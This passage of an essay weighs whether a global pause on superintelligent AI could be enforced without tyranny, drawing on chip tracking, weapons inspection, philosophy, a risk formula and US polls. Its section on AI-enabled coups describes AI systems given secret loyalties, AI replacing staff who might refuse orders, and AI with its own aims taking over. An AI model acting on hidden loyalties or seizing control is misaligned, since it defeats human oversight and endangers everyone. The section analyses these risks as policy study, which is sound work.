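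Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. A single member with credible evidence could decide to strike, and the Council would review the decision. A country leaving the treaty would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable, and other countries could still attack it later if it pursued superintelligence.

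| Provision | Who would mainly feel it |
|---|---|
| Ban on the largest training runs | The companies and governments that can afford them |
| Tracking of newly made chips | A small number of chip designers, factories and suppliers |
| Registration of more than 16 H100s | Data-centre operators, universities and smaller firms |
| Search for unregistered chips | Dealers, repairers and buyers |
| Limits on research | Thousands of individual researchers, and their teachers and publishers |
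| Sanctions and military strikes | Countries that refuse, including people there who had no say |

### Watching researchers

The limits on research come closest to what Barnett predicted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials might track where people with the relevant skills work and place auditors in some organizations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers about their work. A scientist in Canada could therefore have to answer questions from the Chinese government, though Canadian officials might sit in to prevent misconduct.

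Scher and colleagues offer a gentler precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 paid its former weapons scientists to do peaceful work, which kept them from working for states that wanted a bomb. Scher and colleagues also mention harsher possibilities, and suggest in a footnote that governments could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

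Even 70,000 people are fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's population, and most of them would probably never meet an inspector. The ban on teaching and publishing is more troubling, because officials would have to decide which ideas were dangerous and could keep extending the list. The United States has restricted some knowledge in this way since 1946, when Congress made information about building atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had discovered it. The country remained a democracy, but the secrecy helped officials hide the radioactive releases at Hanford.

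The draft also relies on whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum. As with pollution, people in democracies would probably come forward more readily. American officials might therefore learn less from Chinese insiders than Chinese officials would from American ones, and voters in democracies could reasonably worry that other countries were breaking the agreement while their own kept it.

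### Why chips are easier to police than software

Training or running an advanced AI model takes compute, meaning specialized chips and processing time, and governments can trace the chips much as they trace uranium. Policing AI would be far harder if it consisted only of software, because a program costs almost nothing to copy and nobody can recall every copy of a model once a company has published it.

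Few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips use. Inspectors could count new chips as they left a small number of factories and track them to their buyers.

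Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is as much as tens of thousands of homes. Such a site needs big transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 could become quite difficult. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars.

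The smaller the site, the more the search would resemble police work against smugglers. Officials would check sales records and question technicians, then turn to undercover operations and informers. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every group of more than 16 chips, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect officials to take up to two years to find the smallest groups.

They favour a halt, so they may be too optimistic about how easy it would be. But they also report that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and that China is developing its own chip industry. The smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can get past export controls when the buyers' government has little reason to stop them. The treaty would give China a reason to stop the smuggling, if its leaders had come to share the fear behind the treaty.

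### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China to slow down its main rival, though it wants to stay ahead rather than halt AI. Chinese companies got round the ban by renting the same chips in other countries, as Belrose had expected developers to do if their own government imposed a pause. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring some exporters to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

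A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Data centres abroad must identify their users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade existing restrictions.

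The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 and may now have to wait until 2027. Z.AI was also delayed because American companies had become better at preventing rivals from training models on their models' answers. Both forecasts come from unnamed sources and were made a week after the rule took effect.

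If the forecasts are right, one government can slow AI developers on another continent by regulating firms, without watching any programmer at work. But a six-month delay is much easier to achieve than a halt. Z.AI's response also shows the main weakness of controlling chips. In November it released a smaller model and said a new design allowed the model to match others about three or four times its size.

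### When less compute is enough

Suppose that an AI with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that the compute needed halves every year. After ten years, developers would need only about 98 chips of the same kind (100,000 ÷ 2¹⁰). Inspectors could have found the original site by satellite, but would now have to find chips that fit in a few cabinets.

The compute needed for a given level of ability may be falling faster than this. Scher and colleagues, citing work by Anson Ho and others, say it has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two chips would be enough after ten years. This estimate weakens the case for the treaty they want, so they had no reason to exaggerate it.

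| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| One-half | 3,100 | 98 | Less than one |
| Two-thirds | 410 | 2 | Less than one |

Computing power has also become cheaper. Belrose wrote that the amount a given sum buys had doubled every two and a half years, a 16-fold increase in ten years. At that rate, the work of 98 H100s would in ten years cost about as much as the work of six costs today. The draft's ban on research into better AI chips is also meant to slow this trend.

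A limit on training runs would also lose its effect as training came to need less computation. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 850 times the ceiling. If the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year, developers could match that run within the ceiling after just over six years. After just over ten, they could do it without permission. The Council could keep lowering the limits, but more and more people would then have to register their computers and report how they used them.

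Nobody knows how far the computation needed to train a dangerous AI could fall. Barnett used an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to conclude that developers should eventually be able to train an AI as capable as a person with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling at the same figure, and 16 H100s, which nobody would have to register, could do that much computation in two years. The brain estimate is rough, and no one yet knows how to train an AI so efficiently. But the brain gives no reason to think that dangerous AI will always need a large data centre.

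Scher and colleagues accept this, and it is their main argument for restricting research. Without such limits, they write, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. Officials would question thousands of researchers to avoid having to watch billions of computer users. The first row of the table shows the result they hope for. If the ban slowed the fall in the number of chips needed to one-fifth a year, the dangerous AI would still take about 11,000 chips after ten years, enough for satellites to find.

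It is very uncertain whether the ban would work that well. Scher and colleagues expect spies to notice a large secret project, but they admit that a few people with common hardware could work on a different approach to AI. They also point out that progress comes in jumps. By the estimate they cite, the transformer design behind today's language models saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of progress, so a secret group might need only one such invention.

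The draft mainly restricts training, but it warns that if AI systems could already do much of the work of AI research, governments would need more invasive controls and would also have to monitor how people used existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to make this necessary. Leading companies have since handed a growing share of their research to their models, so a treaty signed now would probably have to cover some uses too.

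For a pause of two or three years, governments could mostly rely on inspecting large facilities, even if research continued, but a pause lasting decades would depend on how well they suppressed ideas. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe, and their treaty has no end date.

### Lessons from weapons inspection

Democracies already accept inspections much like the ones in the draft. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and its inspectors use about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. In the United States, two government inspectors work permanently at each commercial nuclear power plant. Few people consider this tyranny, because the inspectors watch reactors and fuel, and legislatures have approved the inspections.

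The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches further into private industry, because many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Members have declared 97 former weapons factories, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, public or private. Scher and colleagues modelled their own rule on this power, but no government used the power in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because none wanted to invite the same demand in return.

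Inspectors can also miss what a determined government is doing. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and let them supervise the destruction of the chemical weapons it had declared. Investigators from the same organization later concluded that the Syrian air force had since dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns. The nuclear treaty has a better record, but India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it. The world has survived these failures so far, but Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

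Belrose rejected the comparison with chemical weapons. Armies could give up poison gas fairly easily because it had limited military use, but AI could be the most useful invention ever made, so governments would be far more tempted to cheat. This objection is serious, but it assumes that governments expect to control what they build. A leader who believed that superintelligence would kill everybody, including its makers, would have no reason to race to build it. The temptation is strongest if leaders disagree about the danger, as they do now.

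Nuclear inspectors have a further advantage because software can't reduce the amount of plutonium or uranium a bomb needs. They can keep monitoring the same materials for decades, while AI treaty inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips as better software reduced the number needed to train a given model.

### Coercing states, inspecting firms and watching people

People who call a pause authoritarian may be objecting to any of three things, the first of which is coercion between states. Sanctions and air strikes can be unjust or reckless, but democracies have used both against Iran's nuclear programme without becoming dictatorships at home. The problem with MIRI's draft treaty is that two governments, one of them authoritarian, would make rules for every other country, including democracies whose voters had rejected the treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025),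 in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that human rights law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate AI at home does not entitle a state to bomb a data centre abroad.

Such a treaty would still fall well short of the world state that Jonas thought would break apart, because MIRI's coalition would have one narrow task and could not annex territory or replace governments. People would give up the potentially very large benefits of more advanced AI but keep the systems they already had.

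Inspecting firms threatens freedom much less. Parliaments can pass the necessary laws, companies can challenge them in court, and voters can remove the ministers responsible. American meat companies may not slaughter animals without a government inspector present, and data centres could operate under similar rules. Officials might abuse their access to steal trade secrets or favour certain companies, but democracies have long experience with such abuses.

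Barnett's objection is strongest when applied to the surveillance of people. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse some of their measures, including the tracking of researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards, and argue that letting a company build superintelligence would endanger freedom more. The safeguards might be adequate while officials had to track only several thousand specialists. They would be much weaker if dangerous training needed only a few chips, because governments would then have to watch anyone with a good computer, which comes close to the universal surveillance Bostrom described. Scher and colleagues call the monitoring of home computers "certainly not morally desirable".

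A democracy could therefore enforce the early years of a pause with inspections and export controls like those it already uses. If the limits on research then failed to keep the amount of compute needed to build advanced AI high, the government would have to choose between ending the pause and policing people's homes.

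## Could the power that prevents a catastrophe become one?

A government that policed people's homes for decades to stop dangerous AI might prevent extinction and still break Jonas's rule, which forbids gambling with either humanity's existence or its essence. People who lived permanently under rulers they could not question or remove would survive, but they might lose much of what Jonas wanted to save.

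### Existence and essence

Jonas arrived at the rule by asking what people may put at stake when they act. Almost everything they do risks something that belongs to others, so he could not forbid such risks altogether. He even allowed a ruler to risk the nation's existence to avert a terrible future, as in a decision about war, because the ruler can assume that the citizens would agree and knows that humanity will go on if the nation is lost. But he did not allow a ruler to use means that could destroy humanity, even to save the nation. He wrote that nobody can assume future people would consent to their own extinction or dehumanization, and that such consent would not count even if someone did assume it.

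His exception for emergencies could therefore cover a dictatorship in one country for the length of a crisis, because people in other countries and later generations would still be free, but not a worldwide regime that nobody could ever end.

Whether tyranny destroys humanity's essence depends on what that essence is. In the last year of his life, Jonas identified it as reason, free will and the capacity for responsibility. Dictators have usually failed to destroy these. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later campaigned for human rights until the government banished him to a closed city. To prevent people like Sakharov from appearing, a regime would probably have to control everyone's upbringing for generations, or alter people with the drugs and genetic techniques Jonas feared. Few tyrannies have come close to doing this, but one that had to last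 as long as the dangerous technology did would have far more time to try.

If humanity may die out without such a regime but may lose its freedom for good under one, Jonas's rule forbids both courses, because he held that no opposing chance could make a risk of this kind acceptable. A heading in the same chapter gives priority to the duty to exist, which suggests that he would have put preventing extinction first. Apel thought Jonas already leaned too far that way. According to Andrén's *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (2019), Apel also thought Jonas ignored the conditions under which people would survive. Apel's criticism does not account for the word "essence" in Jonas's rule, but the rule does not specify how much freedom people may give up to survive.

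### Jaspers's two dangers

Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist turned philosopher, had written about this conflict two decades earlier. The Nazis removed him from his university chair in 1937 because his wife was Jewish, and American troops reached Heidelberg in 1945 only weeks before the couple were due to be deported. In *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* ("The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man", 1958), Jaspers argued that totalitarian rule was the only danger as serious as the bomb, because the bomb could end human existence and totalitarian rule could make it not worth living. By totalitarian rule he meant a system of terror that wipes out all freedom and dignity, not every dictatorship. *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers* (Bouvier, 2024) recounts that the book was a popular success. It also won the Peace Prize that Jonas would receive in 1987.

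Jaspers then asked whether people should risk the end of humanity to defend their freedom. According to Joas's *Frieden oder Freiheit* (2025), Jaspers approached the question cautiously. He considered that a nuclear war might leave some survivors who could begin again, and that a totalitarian regime might change or destroy itself from within. But he thought that everyone who had built anything in history had valued freedom above life. If people no longer did, he suggested, the humanity that survived would not be fully human. Joas concludes that Jaspers was prepared to take the risk, and reads Jaspers's book as a plea for arming the West with nuclear weapons.

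The philosopher Günther Anders dismissed Jaspers's claim in 1959 as a "two hells axiom". He argued that living under a regime is not comparable to extinction, because a regime can change. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons take away freedom too, because countries that have them can blackmail those that don't. Jaspers never replied in public and, Joas notes, did not repeat the claim in later publications.

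Events have so far supported Anders. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and many people who would have died in a nuclear war in 1958 lived to see Eastern Europe become free. But there were always free and richer countries outside the Soviet Union, and its people and leaders could compare their own country with them.

Foreign armies, not Germans, overthrew Hitler. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt* that appears in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, Jaspers warned that if dictators took over Britain and America from within, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". He still believed that nobody could enslave people forever, but he called this a very distant comfort.

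For the same reason, Jaspers did not want one power to keep the peace everywhere. In 1949 he contrasted a world empire, which would rule by force from a single place, with a world order based on law. The order would start as a federation of countries that were already free, and others would join because they were persuaded (Schelkshorn 2026, *In the Shadow of Modern Colonialism*). Arendt admired Jaspers but doubted that even this was safe. In a passage that Bouvier quotes, she wrote that federated police forces would replace national armies, and that experience with modern police states gave little reason for optimism. But in the 1960s Jaspers recommended that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly destroy China's capacity to make nuclear bombs. This resembles the strikes that MIRI's draft treaty would permit.

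### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

Anders's reply holds only as long as regimes can change, so it matters why they have changed before. The American economist Bryan Caplan examined this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nazi rule ended because Germany lost the war. In the Soviet Union and China, totalitarian rule softened mainly because the founders died and their successors did not share their zeal. Stalin's successors released most of the prisoners from his camps, and Mao's allowed private business.

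In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan called succession the key to a regime's longevity. A regime can try to raise loyal successors by shielding them from foreign ideas, but it then falls dangerously behind its rivals. The Soviet authorities sent one future leader, Alexander Yakovlev, to study at Columbia University in New York in 1958, and thirty years later he was the main architect of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness.

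The problem of succession that makes a good tyranny unreliable therefore also tends to end a bad one. Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technology would be one that solved this problem, and that the most dangerous political trend would be movement towards world government, because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind. But a tyranny can survive both succession and competition from rivals. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed on power twice, with a rich democracy next door.

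Caplan argued that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes may bring about a worse one. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowered the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admitted that these figures were guesswork, and nobody can check them because there has never been a world government.

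The law professor Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, put the chance that a world government would turn totalitarian within a century or two at far below 50 per cent, but thought the result would be so bad that even a small risk should give people pause. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and their departure was evidence to the rest of the world of how bad the regime was.

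The philosopher Toby Ord came to the subject through his concern with human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), he counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe because, like extinction, it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. A small group might force such a world on everyone else, as Caplan feared. But Ord thinks people could also drift into one that nobody wants through competition no one can stop, or most people could choose one because they believed in a mistaken ideology. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites both writers.

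A benevolent tyranny might become a dystopia that most people want. If it taught its subjects for generations that only obedience had saved them from extinction, they might sincerely support it and have no way to find out whether the danger had passed.

### Rulers who need nobody

Until now, every ruler has needed other people to carry out orders. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, civil servants refused to work for him and unions called a general strike. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev failed. In December 2024, the South Korean president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament, but many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

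In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) also observe that dictators need personnel to use military force and civil servants to govern, but they argue that AI could remove this protection. They are concerned with future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack. Their research organization, Forethought, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects as the people most likely to stage such a coup, and warns that it could happen even in established democracies.

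If an army or ministry replaced its staff with AI, its head could make the whole workforce loyal to one person. Human officials differ in their opinions, and any of them might resign or talk to a journalist. Someone who helped build an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty, and the institutions that later relied on it might not detect this. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

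In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson described several ways AI could enable a coup. Plotters might subvert existing armed forces, or a private group might build its own. Elected leaders might also use AI to dismantle the checks on their power, as some have already done without it.

Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, and no government can fight a war without soldiers, so the case rests on reasoning about systems that do not fully exist. But the protection that comes from people being able to refuse orders could disappear gradually, even where nobody is planning a coup, because each office that automates its work to save money loses some of the people who might have refused.

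AI would also make power easier to keep. A dictator's instructions could outlive him, because the systems that carried them out would not age or lose faith, and their owners could copy them. Caplan feared this kind of technology, which solves the problem of succession. Rulers whose factories ran without workers would not have to fear a strike. If they also ruled the whole world, both of the limits Caplan described would be gone, and so would Anders's reason for preferring tyranny to extinction.

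A dictator could still lose power if members of the ruling group turned on one another or the AI systems turned on all of them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it under control. A human coup would therefore make it much easier for AI with its own aims to take over. If that is right, people who fear runaway AI and people who fear dictators have more in common than they tend to assume.

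### Making AI refuse

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse that also bind their own leaders, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. If an army bought from three suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one system would not give anyone control of the whole force.

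An AI trained to obey the law might refuse illegal orders more reliably than a soldier, since it would not fear a court martial. But all copies of a system behave much the same way. The plotters in 1991 would have had to win over one unit after another, while someone who could retrain an army's AI might change every unit at once. The audits will also be hard to carry out as long as researchers cannot reliably check an AI's aims.

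These measures would matter at least as much for an authority set up to prevent catastrophe. An international body that used AI to look for secret laboratories would have the kind of exclusive access to powerful systems that the three researchers warn about, and a good reason to keep its methods secret.

### Control inside AI companies

AI companies usually test and use their newest systems themselves before they sell them. A company that holds back a dangerous system keeps it away from criminals and terrorists, but also leaves it in the hands of a few people. Sharing it with several stakeholders would reduce that concentration but give thieves more places to steal it from. A company could limit that risk by giving outside inspectors supervised access instead of a copy. Without such access, outsiders have to rely on the good intentions of the people who run the system.

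Very few people may control the company itself. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, though he owns only a small part of the shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the company's board.

Anthropic's trust resembles guardianship in one way: it protects the people in charge from investors who might put profit before safety, so more depends on those people's judgement. Ordinary shareholders would not represent the public either, since they vote in proportion to their money. Unlike Plato's guardians, company leaders must obey courts and legislatures, and their employees can leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but almost all the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within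 a week. The staff used their power to overrule the board that was supposed to restrain him, but they could also have used it against him. They would lose much of that power if AI did most of their work.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

The short essay *Singleton* argues that a single world government, or "singleton", would reduce most of the largest risks to humanity, but that a stable and tyrannical one would itself be an existential risk.

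Let *p* be the risk of extinction without central power and *q* the risk with it. Let *r* be the added chance that a surviving humanity ends up under permanent tyranny because of the central power, and *L* how bad that would be compared with extinction, which counts as 1. Without central power the expected loss is *p*. With it, the expected loss is *q* plus the chance of surviving into permanent tyranny, (1 − *q*)*r*, multiplied by *L*. Central power is worth having only if

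q + (1 − q)rL < p, which means r < (p − q) / ((1 − q)L).

Suppose central power would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 4 per cent, and permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. The break-even value of *r* is then 0.06 / (0.96 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. If the added chance of permanent tyranny is higher than that, people are better off without central power. These numbers are illustrative, and different ones would change the answer a great deal.

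| Risk without central power (*p*) | Risk with it (*q*) | Badness of tyranny (*L*) | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.1 | 62.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 1 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 4% | 2 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 75% |

People who think extinction is as likely as not can accept a large risk of tyranny, which helps explain why people who agree about the evils of dictatorship still disagree about a global AI pause. But the fifth row shows that, even for them, a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny is too much if central power barely reduces the danger. Caplan's guesses imply an *r* of about 25 per cent for a full world government, twice the break-even value in the first row. A treaty body that could only inspect chips should carry a much smaller risk, though nobody has a good way of estimating it.

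The risk also grows the longer an authority lasts. If it had a one in 500 chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the cumulative chance would reach 12.5 per cent in about 67 years. A halt with no end date might therefore stop being worth the risk, even if it was at first, unless the danger it held off had grown too.

No measurement can settle the value of *L*. Jaspers's argument implies a value close to 1 or above it, and people who consider endless oppression worse than death would put it higher still. Anders's reply concerns *r*, since he doubted that any tyranny would be permanent. The formula also leaves out tyrannies that eventually fall, although these have killed tens of millions of people.

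Jonas would have rejected this exercise. He wrote that people can weigh finite gains against finite losses but cannot weigh an infinite loss, and he counted the loss of humanity's essence as infinite. His argument works against gambling for a better life, but it gives no guidance when either choice could bring an infinite loss. People who have to make that choice will end up comparing probabilities, whether or not they write them down.

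Jonas drew a comparison with medicine. One patient may choose to risk a promising but radical cure, he wrote, but humanity as a whole should prefer inadequate palliatives to a cure that might kill. A world state would be a radical cure, and inspections of data centres would be closer to a palliative. Jonas also warned that people are free to take the first step in a technological development but become slaves to it in later steps. He was thinking of genetic and industrial projects, but a surveillance system can acquire the same momentum once police forces and budgets depend on it. His advice favours measures that people can reverse, as long as they are strong enough for humanity to survive.

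### Fear of the state and fear of the race

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks the power needed to prevent a catastrophe is more dangerous than the catastrophe itself. In four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he used the biblical figure of the Antichrist to describe a future world tyrant. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, Thiel expected this person to win power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising safety. His examples of the type included the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

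Readers can see the point without sharing the theology. Jonas wanted people to cultivate a fear of distant catastrophes, and frightened people have given up their freedom before, as Germans did after the parliament fire of 1933. But a danger is no less real because a tyrant could exploit it. Thiel himself told The New York Times in June 2025 that AI and nuclear weapons posed existential risks, and that people should also worry about a totalitarian world state. His interviewer, Ross Douthat, suggested that such a tyrant might use the tools Thiel was building.

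Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, had argued the opposite to researchers who study catastrophic risks. He saw a strong libertarian bias among them, and answered a colleague's warning about the risks of government by saying that "there are also risks of anarchy". With AI, one of those risks is tyranny. If companies and states race without restraint, the winner may have skipped safeguards to get there first, and may gain the exclusive access to powerful systems that Davidson and colleagues fear, which could put one person in charge.

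This changes the calculation, because tyranny is possible either way. Suppose an unrestrained race would give a surviving humanity a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, with the other numbers as in the first row of the table. Central power would then be worth having as long as its total chance of ending in permanent tyranny was below about 22 per cent. Thiel's argument therefore depends on competition keeping power dispersed. Competition has often done so among ordinary companies, but nobody knows whether it would if one AI system could improve itself much faster than its rivals.

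Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares both fears. His essay "My techno-optimism" (2023) proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is very hard to hack. Most of these would be worth having even if no catastrophe threatened, and people could use them without having to trust a world authority. But no one has a comparable defence against a superintelligent machine.

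In January 2025 Buterin added a fallback for that case. Governments could require industrial-scale AI chips to contain a component that lets them run only with new digital signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. By withholding their signatures, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off a rival's computers and leave a friend's running, which would make this power a poor tool for a tyrant. The protection would fail if anyone found a way to make chips without the component, and a government with its own chip factories would have the best chance of doing that.

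## Are democracies able to restrain AI?

Jonas ruled out democracy in 1979 because he thought voters always put their present interests first. AI is a good test of this because many people who study it think it could destroy humanity, and pollsters have repeatedly asked the public about it. Most Americans say they want AI companies to slow down, but Congress has passed no law requiring them to. The reasons for this matter because a dictatorship could remove only some of the obstacles.

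### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, which The Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast, but 54 per cent of Republicans agreed.

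The same month, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, or 73 per cent in total. "Somewhat concerned" could cover anything from a passing doubt to real fear, so the 38 per cent is probably the better measure of how many people take the danger seriously.

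More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A year earlier, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two-thirds of adults had supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Many of them would presumably have accepted a slowdown if given Quinnipiac's options.

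Most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent of 1,330 people surveyed held this view, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

### Fear for the future or for themselves?

None of these questions mentioned people not yet born, and many respondents seem to have been thinking of their own lives. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more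 harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI acting on its own.

The polls are therefore compatible with Jonas's belief that voters put their present interests first, but they count against the conclusion he drew from it, that voters will reject restraint. He thought fear could be enough against dangers close at hand, and many voters now see AI as such a danger. If they expect to lose their jobs or their lives to it, they have selfish reasons to want the restraint that later generations would also want. Voters might behave very differently if a technology made everyone alive richer but ruined the world in 2200.

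### What would people give up?

It is easy to support restraint when it has no drawbacks. Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 per cent were still in favour. But people who already think AI is developing too fast would hardly see a slowdown as a drawback. The same problem affects another of the poll's results, reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), in which 81 per cent said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation.

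Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, and polls differ on whether voters would accept it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) reports that respondents to a Politico poll in September were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Support for restraint therefore seems to weaken when people think a rival will benefit,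 though the polls used different wording and are hard to compare.

Almost nobody has asked Americans how much they would pay to restrain AI, but Politico did ask whether they would accept higher energy bills for a local data centre. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area, falling to 23 per cent if it added 5 dollars to their monthly energy bill and 12 per cent if it added 50. In this case, concern about household bills helps those who want to slow AI down. But if 60 dollars a year deters more than a third of a data centre's supporters, a similar charge for AI safety might deter many supporters of restraint.

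Most people would accept a slowdown in AI much more easily than the decades of austerity Jonas had in mind. They might lose a great deal if more advanced systems would have cured diseases, but people rarely feel the loss of treatments they never had.

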